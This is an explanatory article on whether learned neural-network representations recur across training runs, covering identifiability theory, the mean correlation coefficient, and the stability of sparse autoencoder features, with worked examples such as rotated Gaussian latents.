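# Run-to-run consistency of learned representations: why interpretability needs it and what identifiability results guarantee

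## Latent dimensions, random seeds and how two runs are compared

A deep neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of numbers, called the input's representation, and computes its output from that vector. Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training, for example by showing that one number rises whenever the face in a photograph turns to the left. Such a finding concerns one trained network, and it may not carry over if retraining the network from a different random start arranges the representation differently.

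Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which repeated trainings give the same representation. Some researchers study it by retraining a model and comparing the results. Others prove identifiability theorems, which state conditions under which a model and its data determine a single representation, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering its dimensions. Here, a run is one complete training of a model, and two runs share their architecture and data and differ only in the random seed.

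### A small example: the variational autoencoder

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised version of a collection of black 28-by-28-pixel images, each with one white square. Each image has 784 pixel values, but the squares differ only in horizontal position and size, so two numbers are enough to redraw any image.

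A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a model that can learn such a short description without anyone telling it about position or size. It has two networks and one fixed assumption:

- The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension, that is, for each coordinate of the short description $z$. These define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution $q(z|x)$ over latent vectors. The vector of means serves as the representation of the image.
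- The decoder takes a latent vector $z$ and outputs a probability for every pixel value, written $p(x|z)$.
- The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution that latent vectors should follow across the whole dataset. In the plain VAE it is a standard Gaussian: every dimension has mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others.

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

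$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term rewards reconstruction: it is high when the decoder, given a latent vector drawn from the encoder's distribution, assigns high probability to the original image. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from the prior, and it penalizes encoding information about the image. A latent dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats to this penalty. A dimension that ignores the image and matches the prior adds nothing, so a VAE with more dimensions than it needs may leave some of them as noise. The full expression is usually called the evidence lower bound because it is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

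This objective does not depend on which dimension encodes which factor, so a run that encodes position in dimension 1 and size in dimension 2 scores the same as a run that encodes them the other way round.

Which of the two arrangements comes out can depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed fixes the initial weights of both networks and, in most set-ups, the order of the training images and the latent vectors drawn during training. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a dataset, can also begin from a random guess, but it is guaranteed to reach the same answer. Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don’t Need u*, contrast this with the VAE, whose objective has many local peaks and whose training has no such guarantee. They ask whether a VAE's meaningful-looking dimensions are a reliable product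 of the method or a chance result of one seed.

### What identifiability means

The term "identifiability" comes from statistics, where it applies to parameters. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions over the data, so that unlimited data would determine the parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) illustrate this with a coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and printing "heads" if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give heads about 84% of the time, and no number of tosses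 can distinguish them.

Almost no neural network is identifiable by this standard, because swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. This ambiguity is harmless, since interpretation depends on whether the representation is fixed, not on whether the parameters are.

So the definition moves from parameters to representations. Write $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ for the representations that two optimal solutions give to an input $x$. "Optimal" here means that both reach the lowest possible expected loss (for a VAE, the highest possible value of the objective above). The representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for any two such solutions, the class contains a transformation $h$ with

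$$f(x) = h(f'(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The same $h$ must work for all inputs. Nelson and colleagues also allow a tolerance. They call a representation nearly identifiable if $f(x)$ and $h(f'(x))$ are always within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each other, and their theorems bound $\epsilon$.

The comparison depends on how broad the class of allowed transformations is. In the table below, run A has learned the squares perfectly, with dimension $a$ tracking position and dimension $b$ tracking size. The middle column gives the two dimensions that run B might have under each class.

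| Class of transformations | Run B's two dimensions | Does a single dimension keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | $b$ and $-a$ | Yes, after renumbering and a change of sign |
| Rotation | $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | No |
| Affine map | $2a+b+1$ and $a+2b$ | No |
| Arbitrary invertible map | $a$ and $b$ after turning each point $(a, b)$ about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin | No |

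The classes are ordered from strictest to loosest, and each contains the one above it (if "rotation" includes reflections). Identifiability up to signed permutation is therefore the strongest of the four guarantees. It lets someone who has labelled the dimensions of run A transfer every label to run B. The sign remains undetermined because the images don't determine whether position increases from left to right or from right to left.

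Even a rotation destroys the labels, since each of run B's dimensions now mixes position with size, but it preserves distances, so two images that are close together in run A are equally close in run B. An affine map, which multiplies by an invertible matrix and adds a constant vector, can also stretch and shear, so it may change distances. It still keeps flat boundaries flat, and anything that can be read off with a weighted sum of run A's dimensions can also be read off with a weighted sum of run B's. That is enough for many uses. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) point out in *ICE-BeeM* that a classifier built on the representation may be unaffected, whereas a causal discovery method that tests individual latent variables for independence would fail. Under an arbitrary invertible map, the two runs carry the same information, so they tell the same images apart, but they may have nothing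 else in common.

Two looser versions of the signed permutation are common in the literature. Khemakhem and colleagues use "strong identifiability" for permutations in which each dimension may also have its own scale and offset, and "weak identifiability" for the affine case. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, add a class in which each dimension may pass through its own smooth invertible curve. In both versions, each dimension still represents only one thing. With the curve, equal steps along a dimension may not correspond to equal steps in position, so the order of values is preserved (up to direction) but relative distances may not be.

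The definition of identifiability assumes optimal solutions and unlimited data, and real training has neither. Two runs of an identifiable model can disagree because one stopped before reaching the optimum, while runs of an unidentifiable model can agree because the training procedure favours one of many solutions that score equally well. An identifiability theorem therefore can't replace a retraining experiment, or vice versa.

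### Consistent, or correct?

Even if every run gives the same representation, it might be the wrong one. Nelson and colleagues therefore separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Statistical identifiability, the property defined above, means that all optimal solutions are the same up to a transformation in the class. Structural identifiability assumes that some vector of factors $u(x)$ generated each input (position and size, for the squares), and it holds if every optimal representation can be turned into $u(x)$ by some transformation in the class.

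Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If $f$ and $f'$ are two optimal solutions, then there are permitted transformations $h$ and $h'$ that map each to the truth, so $h(f(x)) = u(x) = h'(f'(x))$. Applying $h^{-1}$ to both sides gives $f(x) = h^{-1}(h'(f'(x)))$. In all four classes in the table, inverting a member or composing two members gives another member of the class, so $f$ and $f'$ differ by a permitted transformation, as statistical identifiability requires. The near version follows similarly: if every run is within a distance $\delta$ of the truth after a rotation, then any two runs are within $2\delta$ of each other after a rotation.

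Results can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. Nelson and colleagues use the example of a linear regression fitted to data from a curve. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is $y = x - 1/6$. Anyone who repeats the regression with enough data will get that line again, because every repetition wrongly assumes that the relation is linear. Yet the line predicts negative values near $x = 0$, where the true curve has none.

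Similarly, every run on the squares might learn the left and right edges instead of position and size. The runs would then agree with each other up to signed permutation, but each would have recovered position and size only up to an affine map, since the edges are position minus and plus half the width. Arguably, though, the edges describe a square just as truly as its centre and width do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and current and resistance fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation with two dimensions and one with four may both be right, at different levels of description. We can't tell from the representation alone which level is wanted, so structural claims always depend on someone's choice of what counts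 as the true factors.

The two properties also require different tests. Researchers need only retrain the model to check agreement between runs. Checking agreement with the truth requires knowing the truth, which is why experiments on structural identifiability rely so heavily on synthetic data.

### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the usual measure for both tests. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use in this field to work by Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka in 2016. MCC compares the learned dimensions with the true factors when those are known, and with the dimensions learned in another run when they are not.

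1. Pass the same inputs through both runs and record the two representations.
2. Compute the correlation between every dimension of run A and every dimension of run B, and drop the signs. With $d$ dimensions in each run this gives a table of $d \times d$ numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Pair each dimension of run A with a different dimension of run B so that the total of the paired correlations is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all.
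4. Average the correlations of the chosen pairs.

In symbols, with $C$ for the table of correlations and $\pi$ for a pairing,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| C_{j,\pi(j)} \right|.$$

Correlation takes no notice of shifts and changes of scale, and dropping the signs removes direction. MCC therefore equals 1 exactly when the runs match up to permutation, sign, scale and offset. (For sparse autoencoders, which write a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, researchers often compare the directions themselves, and cosine similarity then takes the place of correlation.)

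Suppose now that the squares also vary in brightness, and that two runs with three latent dimensions each give these absolute correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Pairing the dimensions in their original order gives 0, 0 and 0.3, an average of 0.10, so the runs look unrelated. The best pairing matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.70. No other pairing averages more than 0.37.

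The MCC of 0.70 is an average of two strong matches and one weak one. Two dimensions reappeared almost unchanged, in swapped order, with correlations of 0.9. The third pair, A3 and B3, has a correlation of 0.3, which means they share 9% of their variance. If A3 was the brightness dimension, it would be wrong to label B3 "brightness". Three pairs at 0.7 each would have given the same MCC. To distinguish these cases, Willetts and Paige sort the pairs from best to worst and plot the running average, which here would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.70 and show the drop.

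More seriously, the average can be high even when no dimension has kept its meaning. Rotating two uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance by 45 degrees, as in the second row of the table of classes, mixes them equally, yet every correlation between the old and new dimensions is 0.71, and so is the MCC. A rotation that mixes four dimensions equally gives 0.5. An MCC of 0.7 is therefore very weak evidence that two dimensions have kept their meaning, but considerably better evidence for fifty.

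Correlated dimensions raise the score further. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the underlying factors are strongly correlated, MCC approaches 1 even for a representation that mixes them all. If position and size are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the affine map from the table, with dimensions $2a+b+1$ and $a+2b$, has an MCC of 0.89 against the original pair. In a dataset where large squares mostly sit on the right, so that position and size correlate at 0.9, the same map has an MCC of 0.99.

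### Alignment first, and scoring on held-out data

A low MCC can mean that the runs hold different information, or that they hold the same information mixed differently across dimensions. To distinguish these cases, Khemakhem and colleagues compute a looser score that aligns the two representations before comparing them. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) calls the two scores strong and weak MCC, after the two kinds of identifiability.

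The alignment uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sum of run A's dimensions and the weighted sum of run B's dimensions that correlate most strongly with each other. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The affine-aligned MCC is the MCC computed on these sums instead of the original dimensions. It is 1 for the pair of dimensions rotated by 45 degrees, correctly indicating that the two runs match up to an affine transformation, but it doesn't measure whether any single dimension can keep its label.

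Willetts and Paige, following Khemakhem and colleagues, kept only 20 pairs of sums, although their models had 50, 90 or 200 latent dimensions. CCA finds the best-matched pairs first, so two runs could score close to 1 on those 20 even if the remaining directions disagreed.

Flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in the sample. With 200 dimensions in each run and no more than 200 inputs, CCA can find perfectly correlated weighted sums in two tables of pure noise. Fitting the alignment on some inputs and scoring it on others addresses this problem. Khemakhem and colleagues learned the alignment on half of the test images and computed MCC on the other half, and Willetts and Paige report results for both halves. A large gap between the halves suggests that the alignment was fitting noise.

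The plain score needs the same care, because searching for the best pairing is also a form of fitting. Joshi and colleagues ran a "null encoder", whose outputs are random numbers unrelated to the data, and reported an MCC of 0.83 with half as many dimensions as samples. Their approximate formula for this chance level, $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ for $m$ dimensions and $n$ samples, gives much lower values at ordinary sizes, about 0.28 for 50 dimensions and 100 samples, and 0.09 for 50 dimensions and 1,000 samples. The formula holds only up to a constant, and the ratio of dimensions to samples evidently does not determine the chance level alone. It is safer to compute the score for random numbers at the experiment's actual size and report it next to the MCC.

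## The argument that an interpretation should survive retraining

A researcher trains a VAE on the white squares, finds that dimension 2 rises with the width of the square, and labels it "size". Whether that label ought to survive retraining depends on what it claims. The argument that it should runs as follows:

1. The label makes a claim about the images, or about what this kind of model learns from them.
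2. The truth of such a claim does not depend on the random seed, which has nothing to do with squares.
3. A second run that starts from another seed and fits the images equally well is equally good evidence of what they contain.
4. If no dimension of the second run tracks size, the label describes an accident of the first seed.
5. Anyone who makes the claim therefore needs grounds to expect a size dimension in other, equally good runs. A theorem might supply them, or a retraining experiment.

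Willetts and Paige asked whether a VAE's dimensions come from the method or from the "luck" of one seed. They argue that without an answer, nobody can take seriously any claim about what those dimensions mean.

A good fit to the data doesn't show that an interpretation is correct. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) distinguish generation from understanding. A model generates well if its distribution over images is close to the true one, whatever its latent variables are, and generative models have improved greatly without anyone working out what their latents represent. Understanding depends on the latents themselves, and models with different latents can have the same distribution over images. In their genomics example, a linear model explains the activity of many genes by a few hidden factors, and biologists read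 each factor as a group of genes that work together. A different set of factors, with different groups, can fit the measurements equally well.

Step 4 is about a single dimension. If the second run learns an affine mixture of size and position, the claim "this model learns size" still holds, but "this model has a size dimension" does not. How much of the representation must recur in the second run depends on how much the researcher claimed.

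### What inconsistency costs in practice

Much of the recent debate concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Researchers therefore train an SAE on the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. They treat each direction in the SAE's dictionary as a feature and label it by examining the texts that activate it.

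Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency should be a standard test for SAEs. If every run gives a different dictionary, other laboratories can't replicate the explanation of a feature or of a circuit built from several features. Labelling also takes a lot of work, because people or language models have to inspect example texts for each feature. After retraining, they must start again unless they can match the new features to the old ones.

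Another of their reasons concerns private data. A company might publish the dictionary and explanations of an SAE that it trained on text it can't release. Outsiders can't check the features against that text, but they can give more credence to a feature that appeared in several independent runs than to one that appeared once.

Song and colleagues add that many existing methods assume consistency. Some researchers hope to find canonical features, a complete set of indivisible and unique units, but a set that changes with the seed isn't unique. Feature stitching, which compares or combines features from different SAEs, needs features that correspond. Song and colleagues also list steering, unlearning, bias removal and ablation, which amplify or suppress chosen features to change what a model does. Their argument seems weaker for these methods, because someone who suppresses a feature can measure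 the effect on the model's output, and that measurement is valid whether or not another SAE would have found the feature. Retraining becomes relevant when that person also claims that the feature is where the model stores the concept.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls identifiability a "bare minimum" for tools with high-stakes uses. The paper gives two reasons. Nobody can recover the true concepts without identifiability, and researchers can measure it on a real language model.

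### From a theorem to stable runs

An identifiability theorem guarantees that a label holds across runs only if the theorem's assumptions hold, training reaches an optimum, there is enough data, and the transformations the theorem permits preserve the label's meaning. Willetts and Paige list the conditions for the identifiable VAE (iVAE), a VAE that also receives side information such as a class label. These conditions are unlimited data, a global optimum, an infinitely flexible generative model, and an encoder that can express the exact distribution of latent vectors given an image.

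Assumptions about the data can fail even in a simple physical system. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) photographed a light source through two rotating polarizers. Five settings determined each picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the two polarizer angles. They gave 60,000 pictures to a method that has an identifiability theorem and ran it from five random initialisations. On simulated pictures, the learned dimensions matched the settings with an MCC of 0.89. On real pictures, the MCC was 0.29, and each initialisation produced a very different graph of causes and effects among the settings.

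An ordinary supervised network recovered all five settings from the pictures, so they contained the necessary information. But the method assumes that the settings determine the picture exactly, and in the real apparatus the light flickers and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise. They also tested methods from two other families, and none of the three consistently recovered the true settings. Most failed even on the simulated data, so a broken assumption can't be the only problem.

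Some assumptions cannot be checked. One theorem covers contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same input. It assumes that the alterations spread evenly in all directions in the space of true factors. Nelson and colleagues point out in their work on statistical and structural identifiability that nobody can verify this without already having the true factors.

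Then there is the optimum. One would hope that two runs very close to it have very similar representations, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that they need not. Their result covers classifiers and language models that choose among outputs $y$ (classes, or next words) with the probabilities

$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

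where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for each output. If two such models give exactly equal probabilities everywhere, their representations differ only by a linear map, provided that the vectors span the whole representation space. Nearly equal probabilities guarantee nothing of the kind.

A small case in the spirit of their proof shows why. Suppose that two classifiers sort pictures into four classes and place every picture of a class at one point in the plane:

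| Class | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Suppose each class vector $g(y)$ points in the same direction as its pictures and has length 10. Both classifiers then give the correct class a probability above 0.9999, and lengthening the class vectors brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Yet a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles only in classifier A, so someone who found an "animal" direction there would not find one in B. Affine maps keep flat boundaries flat, so no affine map connects the two.

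Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had quite dissimilar representations despite performing about equally well. On synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Training can also end further from the optimum. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the inconsistency of SAEs to a loss with many local optima.

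The effect of limited data is harder to isolate because more data usually also means longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share of features that recur across seeds generally rose with the number of training tokens, but stayed near zero throughout for SAEs that used 256 features per input.

Even if all of this holds, the theorem may permit transformations that destroy the label. According to Nelson and colleagues, every run of a GPT-type language model with perfect optimisation and infinite data has the same penultimate-layer representation up to an unknown linear map. This is enough to tell whether a weighted sum of dimensions can detect the past tense, but it doesn't support a label on an individual dimension, such as dimension 412. Under near-identifiability, two runs may also differ by up to $\epsilon$ even after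 alignment. If small and large squares lie less than $\epsilon$ apart in the representation, the guarantee provides no useful information about size.

If a step in this chain fails, the guarantee is lost, but the runs may still agree. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, and the classic proofs that unsupervised models are unidentifiable assume networks that can represent any function, which real networks can't. Willetts and Paige suggest that the architecture, the form of the model and the training method may together favour one solution. For example, a model that clusters coloured shapes could group them by shape or by colour. If its inductive biases always lead it to group by colour, the clusters can serve the same purpose as class labels in an iVAE. In their experiments, models with no guarantee were about as consistent as iVAEs.

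### When only one network matters

An engineer who audits a deployed chatbot may not care what another training run would have produced, because the audit is about this chatbot, including whatever it learned by chance. This objection denies step 1, and it is right for claims about one network. But it doesn't cover the tool used to read the network. An SAE has its own random seed, and the engineer can retrain it without changing the chatbot. If a feature for flattery appears in one SAE and has no counterpart in the next, the chatbot can't be the reason.

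| Claim | Retrain the network? | Retrain the SAE? |
|---|---|---|
| Models of this kind learn a feature for legal citations | Yes | Yes |
| This network represents legal citations along this direction | No | Yes |
| Adding this direction makes this network write legal citations | No | No: add it and see |

Even with one network and no randomness in the tool, the explanation may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several valid ways to interpret a given subnetwork as logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each inside the network. Both passed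 the standard test, which changes a variable in the algorithm and the matching neurons in the network and checks that the effects agree. Each algorithm matched the network in more than one place.

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of the same thing because the explanations serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and level fixed, so their explanations do compete. A method that always returned the same one would look consistent, but the choice would still be arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could instead settle for explanations that let people predict or control the network.

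### Useful features instead of unique ones

Paulo and Belrose take a similarly pragmatic view of SAEs. In the largest model they tested, only 30% of features recurred under a second seed, and they conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. In their view, there are many useful ways to divide the space of activations into categories and subcategories. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that the model will never lie, but this presupposes a single correct list.

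Some features that fail to recur are still meaningful. In one run, the SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts where the feature is active. The best available match in the other run was active on fragments inside longer words, often in non-English text, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. A pragmatist can say that the first feature is real and that the second SAE failed to learn it.

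This position is coherent, but it rules out safety checks that depend on a complete list of features. If a dictionary is one useful selection among many, its lack of a deception feature is very weak evidence about the model, since a dictionary trained with another seed might include one. Song and colleagues obtained much higher agreement between runs with a suitable choice of SAE and training, so they also think the pragmatists give up on consistency too early.

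The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, advise researchers to describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and also to report how many of them recur across seeds. They recommend three tests by intervention as well:

- whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses;
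- whether activating it alone produces the behaviour;
- whether its effects are limited to that concept.

Single features may also be the wrong thing to compare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in a new SAE. Features with a low probability had little effect individually, but as a group they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear, and each run divided these subspaces along different directions. An interpretation of the subspace could then survive retraining even though the label on any one direction would not.

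### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Runs can agree because they share a bias, just as repeated linear regressions can all fit the same wrong line to a curve. Agreement that comes from an architecture's biases can support a claim about what this kind of model learns, which those biases help determine, but not a claim about the images themselves.

Agreement can also come from a choice the experimenter forgot to vary. Other researchers had matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think the good results probably depend on that. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that an SAE's loss levels off early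 in training, while its directions are still close to their random starting values. This could explain the good results, because two SAEs with the same starting values would resemble each other regardless of what they had learned.

The remedy is to vary more than the seed. Barez and colleagues suggest trying several types of SAE, because findings common to all of them are stronger evidence. Even in Paulo and Belrose's main comparison, every SAE had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order.

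### Consistent and still meaningless

A representation could pass every retraining test and still be uninterpretable. Moran and Aragam make this point with principal component analysis, whose factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. They ask first whether people can interpret the factors at all, and then whether the factors correspond to meaningful concepts. Identifiability only partly answers the first question. Knowing which observed variables a factor influences also helps. For example, if a factor influences a group of genes that share a biological function, people can interpret the factor through that function.

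Identifiability does not help determine which concepts are meaningful, because that depends on the application. "Size" might mean physical size, file size or population size. Researchers usually settle this with outside information, such as concept labels or records of the conditions under which they collected the data. This is compatible with the argument for consistency, which treats survival under retraining as necessary for certain claims but never sufficient.

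### Plausible explanations of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a reason to test by retraining even those features that seem to make obvious sense. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In some copies they replaced every weight with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token (a word or part of a word) at the input. They also used the models as they were before training.

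A language model wrote explanations of 100 features sampled from each SAE, based on examples of text on which each feature was active. The same model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks scored lower.

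As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise every time a token occurred. The scores fell to about chance, so the explanations do track something. A random network still gives the same word a consistent vector, and it apparently preserves enough of the text's structure for an SAE to find. However, features from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas those from trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that average explanation scores fail to show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

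Features tied to single words might well recur across training runs, since every run uses the same text. Retraining with a second seed therefore can't replace a comparison with a random network, which tests whether a feature depends on what the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one variant they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest. In another they let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or more. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and editing the model's answers. Two runs with fixed random dictionaries would have essentially no features in common. The SAEs for one of their models had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If those directions were uniformly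 random, the closest match to a given direction in another run would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose found that features which recur in more runs have better explanations on average, but a good explanation of one feature is little reason to expect that feature again under a new seed.

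## Why equally good models can have different latent dimensions

Two runs can fit the data equally well and still have different latent dimensions, because the data may not fully determine the representation. How much is left undetermined depends on the prior and on the functions the decoder can compute. The simplest case is a linear model with Gaussian latents. VAEs have the same ambiguity, as well as larger ones.

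### Rotating a linear Gaussian model

Factor analysis, a statistical method much older than deep learning, assumes that each observation $x$ arises as

$$x = Wz + \text{noise},$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $z$ is a vector of latents with a standard Gaussian prior. Take any rotation matrix $R$, for which $R^\top R = I$, and replace $z$ with $Rz$ and $W$ with $WR^\top$. The product stays the same:

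$$(WR^\top)(Rz) = W(R^\top R)z = Wz.$$

The prior stays the same too, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. The two versions therefore assign the same probability to every observation, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting parameters. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its means and covariances. For two observed variables, the data determine two variances and one covariance, but $W$ has four entries, so the angle of the rotation remains undetermined.

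For the white squares, suppose we record only the left and right edge of each square, as deviations from their averages. Run A has a latent $a$ for the position of the centre and a latent $b$ for half the width, so the left edge is $a - b$ and the right edge is $a + b$, plus noise. A rotation by 45 degrees gives run B these latents:

$$a' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

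In run B the left edge is $\sqrt{2}\,a'$ and the right edge is $\sqrt{2}\,b'$. Run A's dimensions are position and size, while run B has one dimension for each edge. Since $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, so are $a'$ and $b'$. The covariance of $a'$ with $a$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so their correlation is 0.71, and the correlation of $a'$ with $b$ is −0.71. Position and size each account for half the variance of each new dimension.

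This depends on the latents being Gaussian. If $a$ and $b$ were spread evenly over an interval, the points $(a, b)$ would fill a square, and the rotation would turn it into a diamond. In the diamond, an extreme value of $a'$ forces $b'$ towards the middle, so the new latents are uncorrelated but no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to rule out the rotated solution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classic theorem that if the mixing is linear and at most one latent is Gaussian, independence determines the latents up to their order and scale.

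VAEs usually have a standard Gaussian prior, so they have the same rotation problem, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out. A typical decoder network first multiplies $z$ by a weight matrix, which can absorb $R^\top$ just as $W$ did. Collecting data under several conditions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives an example in which two Gaussian latents have the same distribution in every dataset, so a rotated pair fits all the datasets equally well.

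### What a rotation does to the MCC

With two uncorrelated latents of equal variance, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ gives the following absolute correlations between old and new dimensions:

| | New dimension 1 | New dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old dimension 1** | $\lvert\cos\theta\rvert$ | $\lvert\sin\theta\rvert$ |
| **Old dimension 2** | $\lvert\sin\theta\rvert$ | $\lvert\cos\theta\rvert$ |

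The best pairing uses either both cosines or both sines, so the MCC is the larger of $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$. It is smallest at 45 degrees, where the two are equal, and it never falls below 0.71. For a uniformly random angle, we can average over the range from −45 to 45 degrees, where the cosine is the larger of the two, because the pattern repeats every 90 degrees:

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/4}^{\pi/4}\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{4}{\pi}\sin\frac{\pi}{4} \approx 0.90.$$

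Two runs of a two-dimensional model could thus have arbitrary axes and still score 0.90 on average, so a score of 0.90 does not mean near-perfect agreement.

The minimum MCC of 0.71 applies only when the two latents have equal variances. If one latent has three times the standard deviation of the other, a 45-degree rotation produces two dimensions that both correlate mainly with the larger latent. One of them must still be paired with the smaller latent, so the MCC drops to 0.63. As the imbalance grows, the MCC approaches 0.5.

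Adding dimensions lowers the MCC, because a rotation can spread each old dimension over more new ones. For uncorrelated latents of equal variance, the correlations are the entries of $R$, and the squares in each row add up to 1, so a typical entry in $d$ dimensions has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best pairing picks out unusually large entries, but the average MCC can't exceed the average size of the largest entry in a row. For a uniformly random rotation, that average is 0.90 in two dimensions, 0.61 in ten and 0.36 in fifty.

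A high MCC in 50 dimensions rules out a rotation that mixes all of them, but not one that mixes them in small groups. If the dimensions form 25 pairs and each pair rotates by its own random angle, the MCC again averages about 0.90, although hardly any label would still describe its dimension.

### Nonlinear decoders allow more than rotations

A linear decoder can compensate only for linear changes to the latents, but a sufficiently flexible neural network decoder can compensate for any invertible change by undoing it before computing the image. The new model is equally good as long as the changed latents still follow the prior, and many maps other than rotations satisfy this condition.

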